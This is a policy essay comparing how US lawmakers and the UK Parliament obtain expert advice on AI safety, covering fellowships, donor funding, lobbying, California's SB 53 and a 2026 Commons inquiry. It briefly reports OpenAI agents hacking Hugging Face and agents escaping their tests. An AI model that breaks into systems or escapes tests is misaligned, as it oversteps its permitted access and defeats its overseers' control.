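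In the 435-member House, one office's AI hire was unusual enough to make the news. Other offices also have help with AI, but outside organisations recruit and pay many of the people who provide it.

### The office that Congress closed

Congress used to have its own technology experts. A 1972 law created the Office of Technology Assessment, which studied new technologies at the request of committees. Its governing board had six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter wrote a paper for the office on President Reagan's plan to shield the country from Soviet missiles, and concluded that a near-perfect defence was too remote a prospect to serve as a basis for policy. The paper infuriated supporters of the plan, but it gave members an assessment by someone who worked for neither the Pentagon nor a missile manufacturer.

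In 1995, a new Republican majority under Newt Gingrich stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment. Two other bodies have partly filled the gap. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions, often in confidence, and writes background reports, but does not recommend policies. The Government Accountability Office mainly audits federal programmes, but its science and technology team, set up in 2019, also assesses new technologies. Neither is a good substitute for a specialist who can explain a new model's test results on the day they appear, because the research service mostly summarises others' findings and an assessment by the accountability office can take a year.

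Max Moran argues in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (2026) that Congress should rebuild what Gingrich destroyed. On 29 October 2026, five representatives proposed a bill to do so, which would set up a Congressional Office of Technology. The lead sponsor is Mark Takano, a California Democrat, and the only Republican among the five is Jay Obernolte. Another sponsor, the Democrat Bill Foster, said in a statement that Congress had for years been poorly prepared for complex technical issues (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026).

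The new office would have to answer questions within two weeks, which would suit AI much better than the old office's long studies. It would coordinate with the research service and the accountability office to avoid repeating their work. Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*, adds that its staff could include scientists and engineers on leave from universities, companies or research groups for up to a year. But an engineer who expects to return to an AI company may hesitate to give advice that harms it, a problem Congress already has with fellows.

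The bill doesn't specify a budget. The most recent request for such an office was $6 million, while the old one cost more than $20 million a year by the time it closed. Similar bills have failed in earlier Congresses, and this one expires in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it by then, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. They would at least have a Democratic majority and one Republican who has already signed on. The main argument against the bill is that Congress could give the same money to the two bodies it already has. The National Academy of Public Administration recommended roughly this in 2019, after Congress asked for its advice.

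### How fellowships work

Outside organisations have lent scientists to Congress since the 1970s, when the American Association for the Advancement of Science began a fellowship programme. Two newer programmes focus on technology. TechCongress started in the mid-2010s and works only with Congress. Horizon started in 2022, focuses on AI and biotechnology, and also places people in federal agencies and think tanks.

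According to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*, reviewers first read applications without names, and the best candidates then have two interviews. Fellows spend three weeks learning how Congress works and meeting academics, campaigners and companies, then three weeks looking for a host office. TechCongress arranges meetings with interested offices, but the fellows largely decide where to go. Once there, they read bills, meet interest groups, advise other staff and sometimes help organise hearings. TechCongress says fellows rarely get a law passed during their term, and it judges them more by what they learn.

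Horizon likewise trains its fellows and helps them find a host, who then directs their work, but it pays considerably more. The figures below for its 2027 group come from two copies of the Horizon Fellowship call for applications, one of them reposted by Opportunity Desk (2026), while its numbers come from a Horizon job advert. TechCongress lists its 2026 stipends in *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs*.

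| | TechCongress | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts | Members' offices and committees | Congress, federal agencies, think tanks |
| Length | 11 months, or 13 for senior fellows | One to two years |
| Experience | Two to six years, or at least eight for senior fellows | Junior, standard and senior levels; ability counts for more than credentials |
| Pay | $73,500 a year, or $96,720 for senior fellows | $78,000, $130,000 or at least $190,000, plus $17,000 towards benefits |
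| Fellows | 95 so far, including 15 in 2026 | More than 80 since 2022, and 35 more in 2026 |

TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists the hosts of the 15 fellows of 2026. Eight fellows worked for Democrats, six for Republicans and one for the House Appropriations Committee. Nine had AI in their job descriptions, often alongside subjects such as energy, data privacy or the future of work, but none of the 15 descriptions mentions loss of control or catastrophic misuse. Fellows can work on more than a one-line description covers, but they are mainly advisers on technology in general. Horizon's programme is closer to AI safety and has drawn much more criticism.

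The two newspapers that have examined Horizon's role both name the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the legal basis for outside pay. The Act allows temporary staff exchanges between the federal government and bodies such as non-profits. But it refers mainly to executive agencies, so House and Senate ethics rules probably matter more in members' own offices. Those rules allow outside pay for fellows in a genuine training programme. TechCongress tells its fellows to follow the same rules on conduct and gifts as employees, and requires them to sign a statement that they have no conflict of interest.

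### Should donors pay congressional staff?

Politico accused Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, of using fellowships to steer Congress. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2022 it set aside nearly $3 million for what became Horizon's first group of fellows. By October 2023, more than a dozen AI fellows held posts in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators who led on AI legislation with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Blumenthal, who was promoting licences for advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

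Open Philanthropy also had ties to the companies that such laws would affect. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and one of its senior staff sat on the board of Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has an interest, or draft laws that could benefit their backers. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted only full disclosure of where the fellows came from, and thought that paying them through Horizon obscured it.

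Other critics objected to the advice itself. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on human extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also thought licences would protect the largest companies, because few others could afford to comply. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, worried that Congress would act on AI only once and then lose interest.

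Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, replied that the programme pursued no policy goals, did not choose fellows for their views on long-term risk and did not send them to particular offices. But Politico also found a document from August 2022 in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also welcomed a diversity of views. Zwetsloot said Horizon now operated independently of Open Philanthropy, but did not say how much of its money still came from there. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said rules for frontier models would burden the richest companies most, and so help their smaller rivals.

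The claim that the donors wanted to enrich AI companies is the weakest part of the case. Moskovitz had promised to give any profits from Anthropic to charity, and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, publicly opposed licences. But a donor who sincerely fears a catastrophe still wants particular laws, and may be more determined than one who only wants a profit. Skaggs's demand for disclosure applies to both kinds of donor. Disclosure would also burden fellows very little, since a host could publish the name of whoever pays them.

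Horizon has since grown a great deal, and its funding has become broader, though hardly transparent. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile based on tax filings, counts $30.1 million from 11 grant-makers between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave the most, at $11.8 million. The next two largest were the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on gifts from donors who often are not publicly named.

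The Washington Examiner revived the charge in 2025, focusing on chip export controls, which many people who worry about AI safety support. It counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, so the programme does not serve only one party. Horizon answered that its fellows and donors held a wide range of political views and that the hosts directed the fellows' work. Some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic claims about AI. Neither newspaper compared what offices did with and without a fellow, which is necessary to judge the fellows' influence.

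TechCongress has mostly escaped such criticism. It says, in a description reposted by a jobs site, that no funder provides more than a fifth of its budget or has any say over selection, training or placement. But Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE*, a profile of Horizon's grants, lists $240,000 for TechCongress, so the two programmes are not entirely separate. It also lists $150,000 for the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

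Fellows can also influence policy long after their outside funding ends. About a third of TechCongress fellows stay in government, a third go to think tanks or civil society, and a third return to industry in jobs closer to policy. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable evaluation for donors, found that every fellow who had finished the programme by then had remained in policy or public service. Horizon now says that a large majority do. This continued involvement is the main benefit for Congress and also the critics' main worry, because a former fellow on a committee's payroll may write laws for decades.

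Zwetsloot said he hoped government would one day have enough permanent specialists to do without programmes like his. Without such programmes today, many offices would have to rely more on lobbyists, who are also paid by people with an interest in the law.

### Think tanks and the people who fund them

Open Philanthropy funds several of the think tanks that advise Congress on AI. It gave the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, which was almost all of the centre's funding. The centre says it chooses its own projects and recommendations. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for work on the risks of advanced AI in April 2023 and $10 million for biosecurity a month later. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had been the Georgetown centre's founding director. That autumn he joined a trust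 that helps to choose Anthropic's board, and he left the trust in December. Open Philanthropy also funded research on AI risks at the Center for a New American Security, which works mainly on defence. One of that center's researchers later argued for licences.

RAND earns most of its income from government contracts, so $15 million matters far less to it than the grants did to the Georgetown centre. At the Senate hearing in September 2023, Alstott testified alongside the centre's director, Dewey Murdick. Their testimony only partly supports the expectation that privately funded experts would be prominent in Congress, because one of them came from a largely publicly funded institute. A single hearing is also too small a sample to settle the question.

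The campaign groups that warn of catastrophe depend more heavily on a few rich people. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy. The Future of Life Institute got most of its money from a gift by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. US tax law limits how much charities can lobby, so these groups often set up a sister organisation that can lobby freely but whose donors get no tax deduction. ControlAI, which began in Britain, briefs congressional offices directly.

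Groups such as the AI Now Institute and Public Citizen also want strict rules, but mainly because of harm to workers, consumers and privacy. Foundations and individual supporters pay for most of their work. The Cato Institute and the R Street Institute oppose most new regulation on free-market grounds, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which technology companies help fund, warns that regulation would slow American firms. Conservatives are divided, however. The Heritage Foundation, for instance, has hosted Horizon fellows.

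Congressional staff can find an expert for almost any position within a day, but finding out who pays that expert is harder. House rules require outside witnesses to disclose federal grants and money from foreign governments, but not private donations to their employer. A committee could ask about these donations anyway, which would improve disclosure with little effort.

### Company lobbying and election money

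Every three months, lobbyists must report how much they spent, which issues they lobbied on, and whether they contacted the House or the Senate. They don't have to name the aides they met or publish the legislative text they offered. In October 2026, Transformer, the newsletter that published Irwin's article, criticised a leaked AI bill from Anthropic as too weak for a company that claims to put safety first. Without the leak, outsiders might not have seen the bill's wording until a member introduced it.

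Congressional aides would be worse informed if they refused to meet AI companies, but the companies also have the money to influence who sits in Congress. Much of that money goes through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on an election as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate. The largest network in the AI debate is Leading the Future, whose main funders include an OpenAI executive and investors in the company. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the network's aims as blocking state rules on AI and punishing lawmakers who promote them. Two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, founded the rival network Public First to support candidates who favour safety rules, and Anthropic gave $20 million to its advocacy arm.

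Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, tracked this spending for The Intercept, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises the figures. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against a single candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York state legislator who had written a law on frontier AI, lost the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress in June. Leading the Future then became more cautious. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million. Only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending went to closely contested general-election races.

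Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported in November lost, including the South Carolina candidate on whom they spent the most (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Republicans lost almost everywhere that month, mainly over prices, the war with Iran and corruption, so Public First overstated the result when it called it a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. Members will probably remember Bores's defeat instead. He says the money raised the profile of AI as an issue, but a representative considering sponsoring a safety bill may notice mainly that Bores lost.

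### California asked a panel first

In California, by contrast, Governor Gavin Newsom asked three well-known academics to advise him on what to do instead when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group published a draft report in March 2025, took public comments and issued the final version in June.

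The report took no position on any particular bill. It recommended that frontier AI developers publish more about their safety practices and tests, that the law protect employees who report dangers, and that companies report serious incidents to the government. It also called for independent evaluations, with legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith. It advised against relying only on training computing power to decide which companies to cover.

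State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, used the report to expand SB 53, a narrower bill, in July 2025. Newsom signed it in September. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on each new frontier model before or when they release it. It protects whistleblowers and makes companies report critical incidents to the state's emergency office. It still uses a threshold of computing power, but its strictest duties apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A state department has to review the definitions every year.

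Independent evaluation fared worst among the working group's ideas, while its proposals that companies disclose what they already knew did well. One version of the bill would have required yearly audits from 2030, but Wiener removed them before the final vote. The law only requires developers to describe the extent to which they use outside evaluators, and it leaves out the proposed legal protection for outside researchers.

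Li and Rishi Bommasani, the report's lead writer, had both signed the article by seventeen researchers that Casper and colleagues criticised, yet most of their group's recommendations are close to the process rules that Casper and colleagues wanted. The panel also had an advantage that no think tank in Washington has, because the governor who had commissioned its report could veto the bill. Wiener therefore had good reason to stay close to the report.

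Congress could set up a panel like California's, but no single reader of its report would have as much power over the result. A federal law could also undo California's success by overriding SB 53, and Leading the Future still has money to spend on getting such a law passed.

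## How do British MPs and peers get advice on AI safety?

Voters elect the 650 members of the British Parliament's House of Commons (MPs), while prime ministers nominate most members of its other chamber, the House of Lords (peers), who sit for life. Both chambers debate and amend bills, but ministers largely decide which bills are debated, because the government controls the Commons timetable on most days. MPs without a government post usually get thirteen Fridays a session for their own bills, and few of those bills pass without ministers' support.

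Long before Parliament sees a government bill, the minister writes to Cabinet colleagues for their agreement, competes for a place in the year's programme of bills, and instructs government lawyers to draft the text. MPs see little of this stage. On 16 September 2026, Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, about the government's plans for regulation. Narayan (2026) confirmed in his reply that he had not written to Cabinet colleagues on the subject the week before. He enclosed his article from The Times and added that the government was keeping every possible intervention under consideration.

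Once a bill is public, MPs and peers can try to amend it. A government with a Commons majority can usually vote down MPs' amendments. It has no majority in the Lords and often loses votes there, but the Commons can reverse these defeats, and the Lords normally gives way. An expert who wants to add a duty to a bill may therefore do best to approach a peer, whose amendment can at least force ministers to explain themselves or offer a compromise. This is why campaign groups such as ControlAI look for bills to amend.

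Ministers have not brought an AI safety bill to Parliament. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and then won a large majority. In April 2026, an MP asked about independent safety assessments for dangerous systems. Narayan replied in writing that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In a Lords debate that June, a peer complained that the government was legislating on cybersecurity but had "hesitated" over AI safety (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A manifesto promise and willing peers had not been enough to produce a bill without a decision by ministers.

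### What a select committee can do

Most specialist advice on AI reaches MPs through select committees, which examine a department or a subject. They don't pass laws, and separate Commons committees go through bills line by line. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, sets out that committee's powers, which are typical. It can require written evidence and documents, question witnesses, appoint specialist advisers and publish reports. The government then has two months to respond.

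These powers are limited. A committee can summon people in Britain, but it has no practical way to punish someone who refuses. It can't order members of either House, or anyone abroad, to attend. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, repeatedly declined to appear before a Commons committee. Ministers have a duty to reply to a committee's recommendations, but they don't have to accept any of them.

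In 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that the government's new AI Safety Institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, although companies had agreed to this testing at the Bletchley Park summit. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the committee asked the next government to name any developers that had refused. More than two years later, another committee still listed the lack of a legal right to examine models among the main gaps in British policy.

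A select committee does have the advantages of independence and publicity. The Commons elects most select committee chairs, and parties elect their own members, so ministers can't easily replace a critic. Members also come from different parties. Byrne's committee has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. If they agree on a report, ministers can see that a measure has support on both sides of the House, which a think tank can't show by itself.

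### The 2026 inquiry

Byrne's committee came to AI safety through economics. Its earlier inquiry into AI, business and the workforce opened with evidence from two well-known academics, Neil Lawrence and Dame Wendy Hall, according to a transcript from the Business and Trade Committee, as it was then called. The inquiry ended in July 2026 with evidence from three ministers, including Narayan (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026).

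That month, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and the committee turned its attention to safety. On 22 September it published invitations to Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), the accompanying notice, lists possible questions, such as whether the law should require safety tests before release and whether competition would lead companies to lower their standards.

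The agenda for 13 October, *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), names 11 witnesses in three panels, each an hour after the last.

| Panel | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Researchers outside the big companies (4) | Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project; Steven Adler, Guidelight AI Standards; Geoffrey Irving, Resolution; Aengus Lynch, AI researcher |
| Companies (4) | Lord Booth-Smith, Anthropic; Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI; Owen Larter, Google DeepMind; Rob Sherman, Meta |
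| Government (3) | Henry de Zoete, AI Security Institute; Cat Little, Cabinet Office; Alexandra Jones, Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |

The agenda lists no witness with a university post, and none came from the British think tanks that work on AI. The even split between researchers and companies is slightly misleading, because Kokotajlo and Adler are former OpenAI employees, and Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist of the government's AI institute. At least seven of the eight witnesses from outside government had therefore worked for a frontier AI company. Few other people can tell a committee what happens inside these companies.

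The companies mostly sent people who deal with governments, and three of the four had "policy" in their job titles. MPs who wanted a technical explanation of a failed test were therefore more likely to get it from former employees.

Kokotajlo told the committee that "the risk tolerance across the industry is catastrophically high" and that he had left OpenAI because he no longer believed it would act responsibly, as Koopman reported in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* (2026). The MPs put the first panel's claims to the companies and then questioned the officials. In *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee's announcement the next day, Byrne said he had heard whistleblowers warn of catastrophe, companies disagree about the rules, and officials admit that the government had not decided how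 or when to act.

The committee's AI safety hearing looks more like Washington than Jasanoff's account of Britain would suggest. The earlier inquiry opened with two respected academics, as she would expect, but on AI safety the committee set critics against companies. This is only one hearing, however, and the MPs did the cross-examining themselves.

### Guardrails for growth

The committee agreed its report on 10 November, four weeks after the hearing, and published it on 18 November as *Guardrails for growth* (2026), or HC 689 in Parliament's numbering. That is remarkably fast for a select committee, whose inquiries often take the better part of a year. The report names ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety:

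1. Nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. The government has no legal power to get access to models.
3. Nobody independent has to check companies' safety claims.
4. Controls on training, on containment and on the use of models inside a company before release are insufficient.
5. Developers don't have to produce evidence of safety before a release.
6. They don't have to report incidents.
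7. The government can't restrict or halt the deployment of a model.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's weights.
9. People who suffer harm lack adequate means of redress.
10. Whistleblowers lack sufficient protection.

Several of these would make companies disclose more or let others check their work, and so resemble the process rules that Casper and colleagues recommend. A power to halt deployment goes much further. The committee also suggests a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm, and an international convention on AI safety. It wants ministers to explain how all of this would fit with existing law.

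The report's central claim is that frontier AI is advancing faster than people can manage its risks. The footnote to this claim cites the answers to questions 6, 7, 13, 16 and 23 of the oral evidence. Because these numbers are low, the first panel probably gave most or all of the answers. If so, four researchers gave the committee much of the basis for its main conclusion in a single hour. But the committee also cites the head of MI5, the domestic security service, on hostile groups' interest in using AI for attacks and biological weapons.

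The inquiry remains open. The committee will issue a narrow call for written evidence as it takes up each subject, rather than one call covering everything, and the first concerns a global convention. It also plans to track its recommendations and return to unanswered questions. This approach suits a subject that changes every few months much better than a single long report, and experts who missed the October hearing can still take part.

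### From testimony to a recommendation on whistleblowers

The tenth gap connects fairly clearly to the October hearing. Kokotajlo told MPs that he had felt pressure to "mince my words a bit" in public while he worked at OpenAI, and that the company had stopped some internal research and forecasts from being published. Adler, who left in late 2024, described resistance inside OpenAI to calling its technology dangerous, but acknowledged that the culture might have changed since.

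In 2024, Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a promise never to disparage the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

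A weakness of this as evidence for changing British law is that Kokotajlo and Adler worked for OpenAI in California under American contracts, and British employment law mainly covers people who work in Britain. A British law could protect employees of Google DeepMind, which is based in London, or of the London offices of OpenAI and Anthropic, but hardly anyone in San Francisco.

British law is also stronger in one respect than the law that disappointed the letter's signatories. Since 1998 it has protected workers who report a danger to health and safety, even if nobody has broken a law, and a contract can't take this protection away. But an engineer may struggle to predict whether a tribunal would count a worrying test result as such a danger, particularly when the model is still in the laboratory and has harmed nobody. A law that named severe AI risks, and an official body to which staff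 could report them, would remove much of that doubt. The testimony supports such a law reasonably well, although the law would not reach the American head offices.

### What the government has said

The government has until about 18 January 2027 to reply formally to the report and had not done so by early December. In the last week of November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a related promise to free victims of crime and workplace harassment from non-disclosure agreements, which forbid people to reveal certain information. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Meta executive who wrote a critical memoir about the company, welcomed the promise in a lecture in London but asked for much more. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's report of the lecture, quotes her argument that parliaments, the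 press and the law are all "outside the building". She believes the public relies on people silenced by their contracts to warn it about AI. Burnham's promise would not help a researcher who wants to disclose a dangerous test result.

On 30 November, Burnham answered questions from MPs, probably in the Liaison Committee, where select committee chairs question the prime minister a few times a year. Byrne asked how the government would respond to AI systems that were advancing faster than anyone's ability to keep them safe. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the prime minister set out four principles:

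- People must keep control of AI at every level, and be able to tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers must be open about the risks they know of, and report incidents rapidly.
- Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the companies.
- Developers should aim to make AI a force for good and keep powerful models away from bad actors.

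Byrne told Burnham that these principles echoed many of those in the committee's report, and the two sets clearly overlap on incidents and independent checks. Burnham did not mention whistleblowers, compensation or a legal right to examine models in the exchange, and he did not promise a bill. He presented the principles as the start of an international conversation that Britain would lead when it takes over the G20 presidency.

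Prime Minister Burnham said that his intervention had come from the AI Security Institute, conversations with other leaders, and talks with the leading AI companies, some of which had told him that governments needed to act. He did not cite the committee's report, though it may have contributed to his change of tone.

### How the AI Security Institute brings experts into government

Burnham read MPs two passages from a letter he had received from the AI Security Institute the day before. The institute told him that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. It was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The government published the letter the same day.

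The institute began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million of public money, chaired by the investor Ian Hogarth. According to Hogarth, the responsible department then employed only one full-time researcher on frontier AI. He recruited Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Some academics, such as the Oxford neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield, kept their university posts while working for the institute.

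To attract such people, the government had to pay more than civil servants usually earn. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs at about £65,000 to £145,000 a year, made up of a normal salary plus a large allowance for technical skills. The top of that range is well above an MP's salary but far below what a leading AI company pays. By then the institute had more than 100 technical staff, probably more AI safety specialists than all of Parliament's committees and research services could employ.

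The institute's staff work for ministers. In the written answer of April 2026, Narayan described its role as building evidence about risks "to inform government decision making". Parliament gets that evidence in several ways but controls none of them. The institute publishes much of its research, and ministers draw on its work in debates and letters. In January 2025, for example, the then technology secretary sent the first *International AI Safety Report* to the chair of the Science Committee (Kyle, 2025).

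The institute's leaders also give evidence in person. Hogarth appeared before a Lords committee in September 2023, when the taskforce was a few months old, and Henry de Zoete, the institute's present director, was on the third panel in October 2026. But civil servants give evidence on behalf of their ministers and should not criticise government policy. If an MP asks one of the institute's officials whether Britain needs a law on testing, the official can describe what the tests found but must leave the question to the minister. Irving was free to answer it because he had left the institute. The institute helps Parliament partly by training people who later leave and can then say what they think.

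The institute's position is also insecure. As Byrne's committee points out, it is not a regulator and relies on companies to cooperate. They don't have to show it a model before release, tell it about an incident, or act if it disagrees with their own testers. This matters to MPs too, because a company that stops cooperating with the institute also cuts off one of Parliament's few independent sources of advice.

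The institute is probably Britain's most distinctive channel for AI safety advice to the executive. Other governments have similar bodies, but few of these have grown so quickly into a large team of specialists who can test unreleased models and write directly to the head of government. Its letter reached the person with the most power over legislation, much as California's expert report reached the governor who could veto a bill. The case for calling the institute Britain's most distinctive channel to lawmakers is much weaker, because MPs and peers can't commission a test, and they learned of the letter because the prime minister chose to read it to them.

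### Parliament's own specialists

MPs and peers need advisers who don't work for ministers. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) is Britain's technology assessment office. It started in 1989, largely on outside donations, and became permanent in 2001, six years after the US Congress closed its own office. POST serves both Houses and makes no recommendations. It is best known for its four-page briefings. Staff interview specialists before writing them, and outside experts review them before publication. In January 2024 it published one on the policy implications of AI.

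POST also runs fellowships, mainly for doctoral students, who usually spend about three months in Parliament and help write a briefing. Research councils and learned societies fund most of the fellowships. These fellows have far less chance to influence a law than a Horizon fellow in a congressional office. The scheme avoids most of the dispute over donors seen in the US because the money is largely public and fellows don't advise individual politicians. However, it gives very little help to an MP who wants to write an AI amendment.

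The House of Commons Library answers MPs' questions in confidence and publishes background papers. Its introduction, *AI safety* by Rough (2026), came out on 12 October, the day before the big hearing. Rough calls AI safety an emerging concept and notes that experts disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them. A briefing like this lets an MP with no technical background follow the argument between the first two panels, but can't settle it because the Library's staff don't test models and have to remain neutral.

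Peers have very little staff, but many have expertise of their own, and their committees often have time for longer inquiries. The transcript *Large language models* (2023) records the first session of one such inquiry, by the Lords Communications and Digital Committee. Hogarth and Neil Lawrence of Cambridge gave evidence, along with the head of the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI) and a policy executive from the company Stability AI. Lawrence had also been one of the two academics at the opening of Byrne's earlier inquiry. British committees seem to return to a small group of trusted people, as Jasanoff would expect. This can discourage outsiders, but anyone who joins the group may be able to advise both Houses for years.

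The subject of an inquiry also affects whom the members hear. When MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights studied AI, they concentrated on discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy. At their first public session, they heard from academics and non-governmental organisations, including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, according to a UK Parliament transcript. In September 2026 they reported that the law was patchy, that no single body coordinated regulation, and that developers could too easily pass liability to the organisations that use their systems.

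That last complaint overlaps with the ninth gap in the report by Byrne's committee, though one committee started from facial recognition and the treatment of prisoners and the other from agents that escape their tests. An AI safety expert may gain allies by finding such overlaps, because a rule on developers' liability would attract MPs who have no interest in loss of control.

### Think tanks and informal groups

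The Ada Lovelace Institute, set up in 2018 by the Nuffield Foundation, a charity, studies how AI affects people and society and often gives evidence in Parliament. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience concentrates on extreme risks from AI and biotechnology and works mostly with officials. GovAI, which started at Oxford University, does more academic research on frontier AI and trains people who often go on to work in government or at companies. The Tony Blair Institute is much larger and generally more enthusiastic about AI. Larry Ellison, the founder of the software company Oracle, has given it very large sums, so MPs have as much reason to ask about its funding as American critics had to ask about Horizon's.

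Universities also brief MPs directly. At Evidence Week in July 2026, Oxford researchers Robert Trager and Amro Awad warned that Britain could not count on access to the most advanced AI. According to *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026), the Oxford Martin School's account of the event, they said that Britain hosts about 4 per cent of the world's computing capacity for AI but has sovereign control over only about 0.1 per cent. A public fund for research in England helped pay for their visit.

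A day later, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published a report warning of much the same danger. The school notes in its account how closely the committee's conclusions matched the research. But a committee has to agree its text before publication, so a briefing the day before can hardly have changed it. The researchers might have influenced the MPs earlier, or both groups might have noticed that American export controls had just forced Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models temporarily.

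All-party parliamentary groups, which are clubs of MPs and peers who share an interest, are a less formal route. They have no official powers, and outside organisations often do their administrative work. The Big Innovation Centre, a think tank, provides the secretariat for the group on AI. Participants in the group's *AI Cybersecurity and Data Privacy* meeting (2025) included an MP who co-chairs the group, two peers, a BBC journalist and specialists from Airbus Protect and Santander. It is probably easier for an expert to get into such a meeting than to appear before a select committee, but the government doesn't have to reply to anything said there.

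### Matt Clifford and the Anthropic job

Because Britain has few senior specialists in AI policy, the same people can advise the government, run a public body and work for a company within a short time. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, was the founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious research. He represented the prime minister in preparing the Bletchley Park summit and answered MPs' questions about it a week after it took place, at the Science Committee hearing transcribed in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). He later wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan.

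On 2 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Clifford was joining the company. Stan reported in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (2026) that Clifford became managing director of international affairs, in charge of dealings with governments outside North America, and planned to keep his ARIA post. The government had already agreed to him holding both roles.

Dame Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, objected two days later. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a public letter to Narayan, she called the new post a global lobbying role and the overlap "a clear conflict of interest". She asked how the government had assessed the conflict, how it would protect ARIA's independence, and what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having Clifford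 sit out certain decisions, and whether voluntary commitments by AI companies were still enough after the Hugging Face incident.

Clifford decided to resign on 6 September and announced it the next day, saying he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. The Guardian, which Stan cites, reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Onwurah said that questions remained, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

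The science minister, McDonald (2026), answered her on 18 September. Officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and assessed the conflict under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies. In August they agreed that he would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and would not use ARIA's information to help the company. He was to remain chair until 6 November, even after resigning. During those two months, ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was applying the safeguards.

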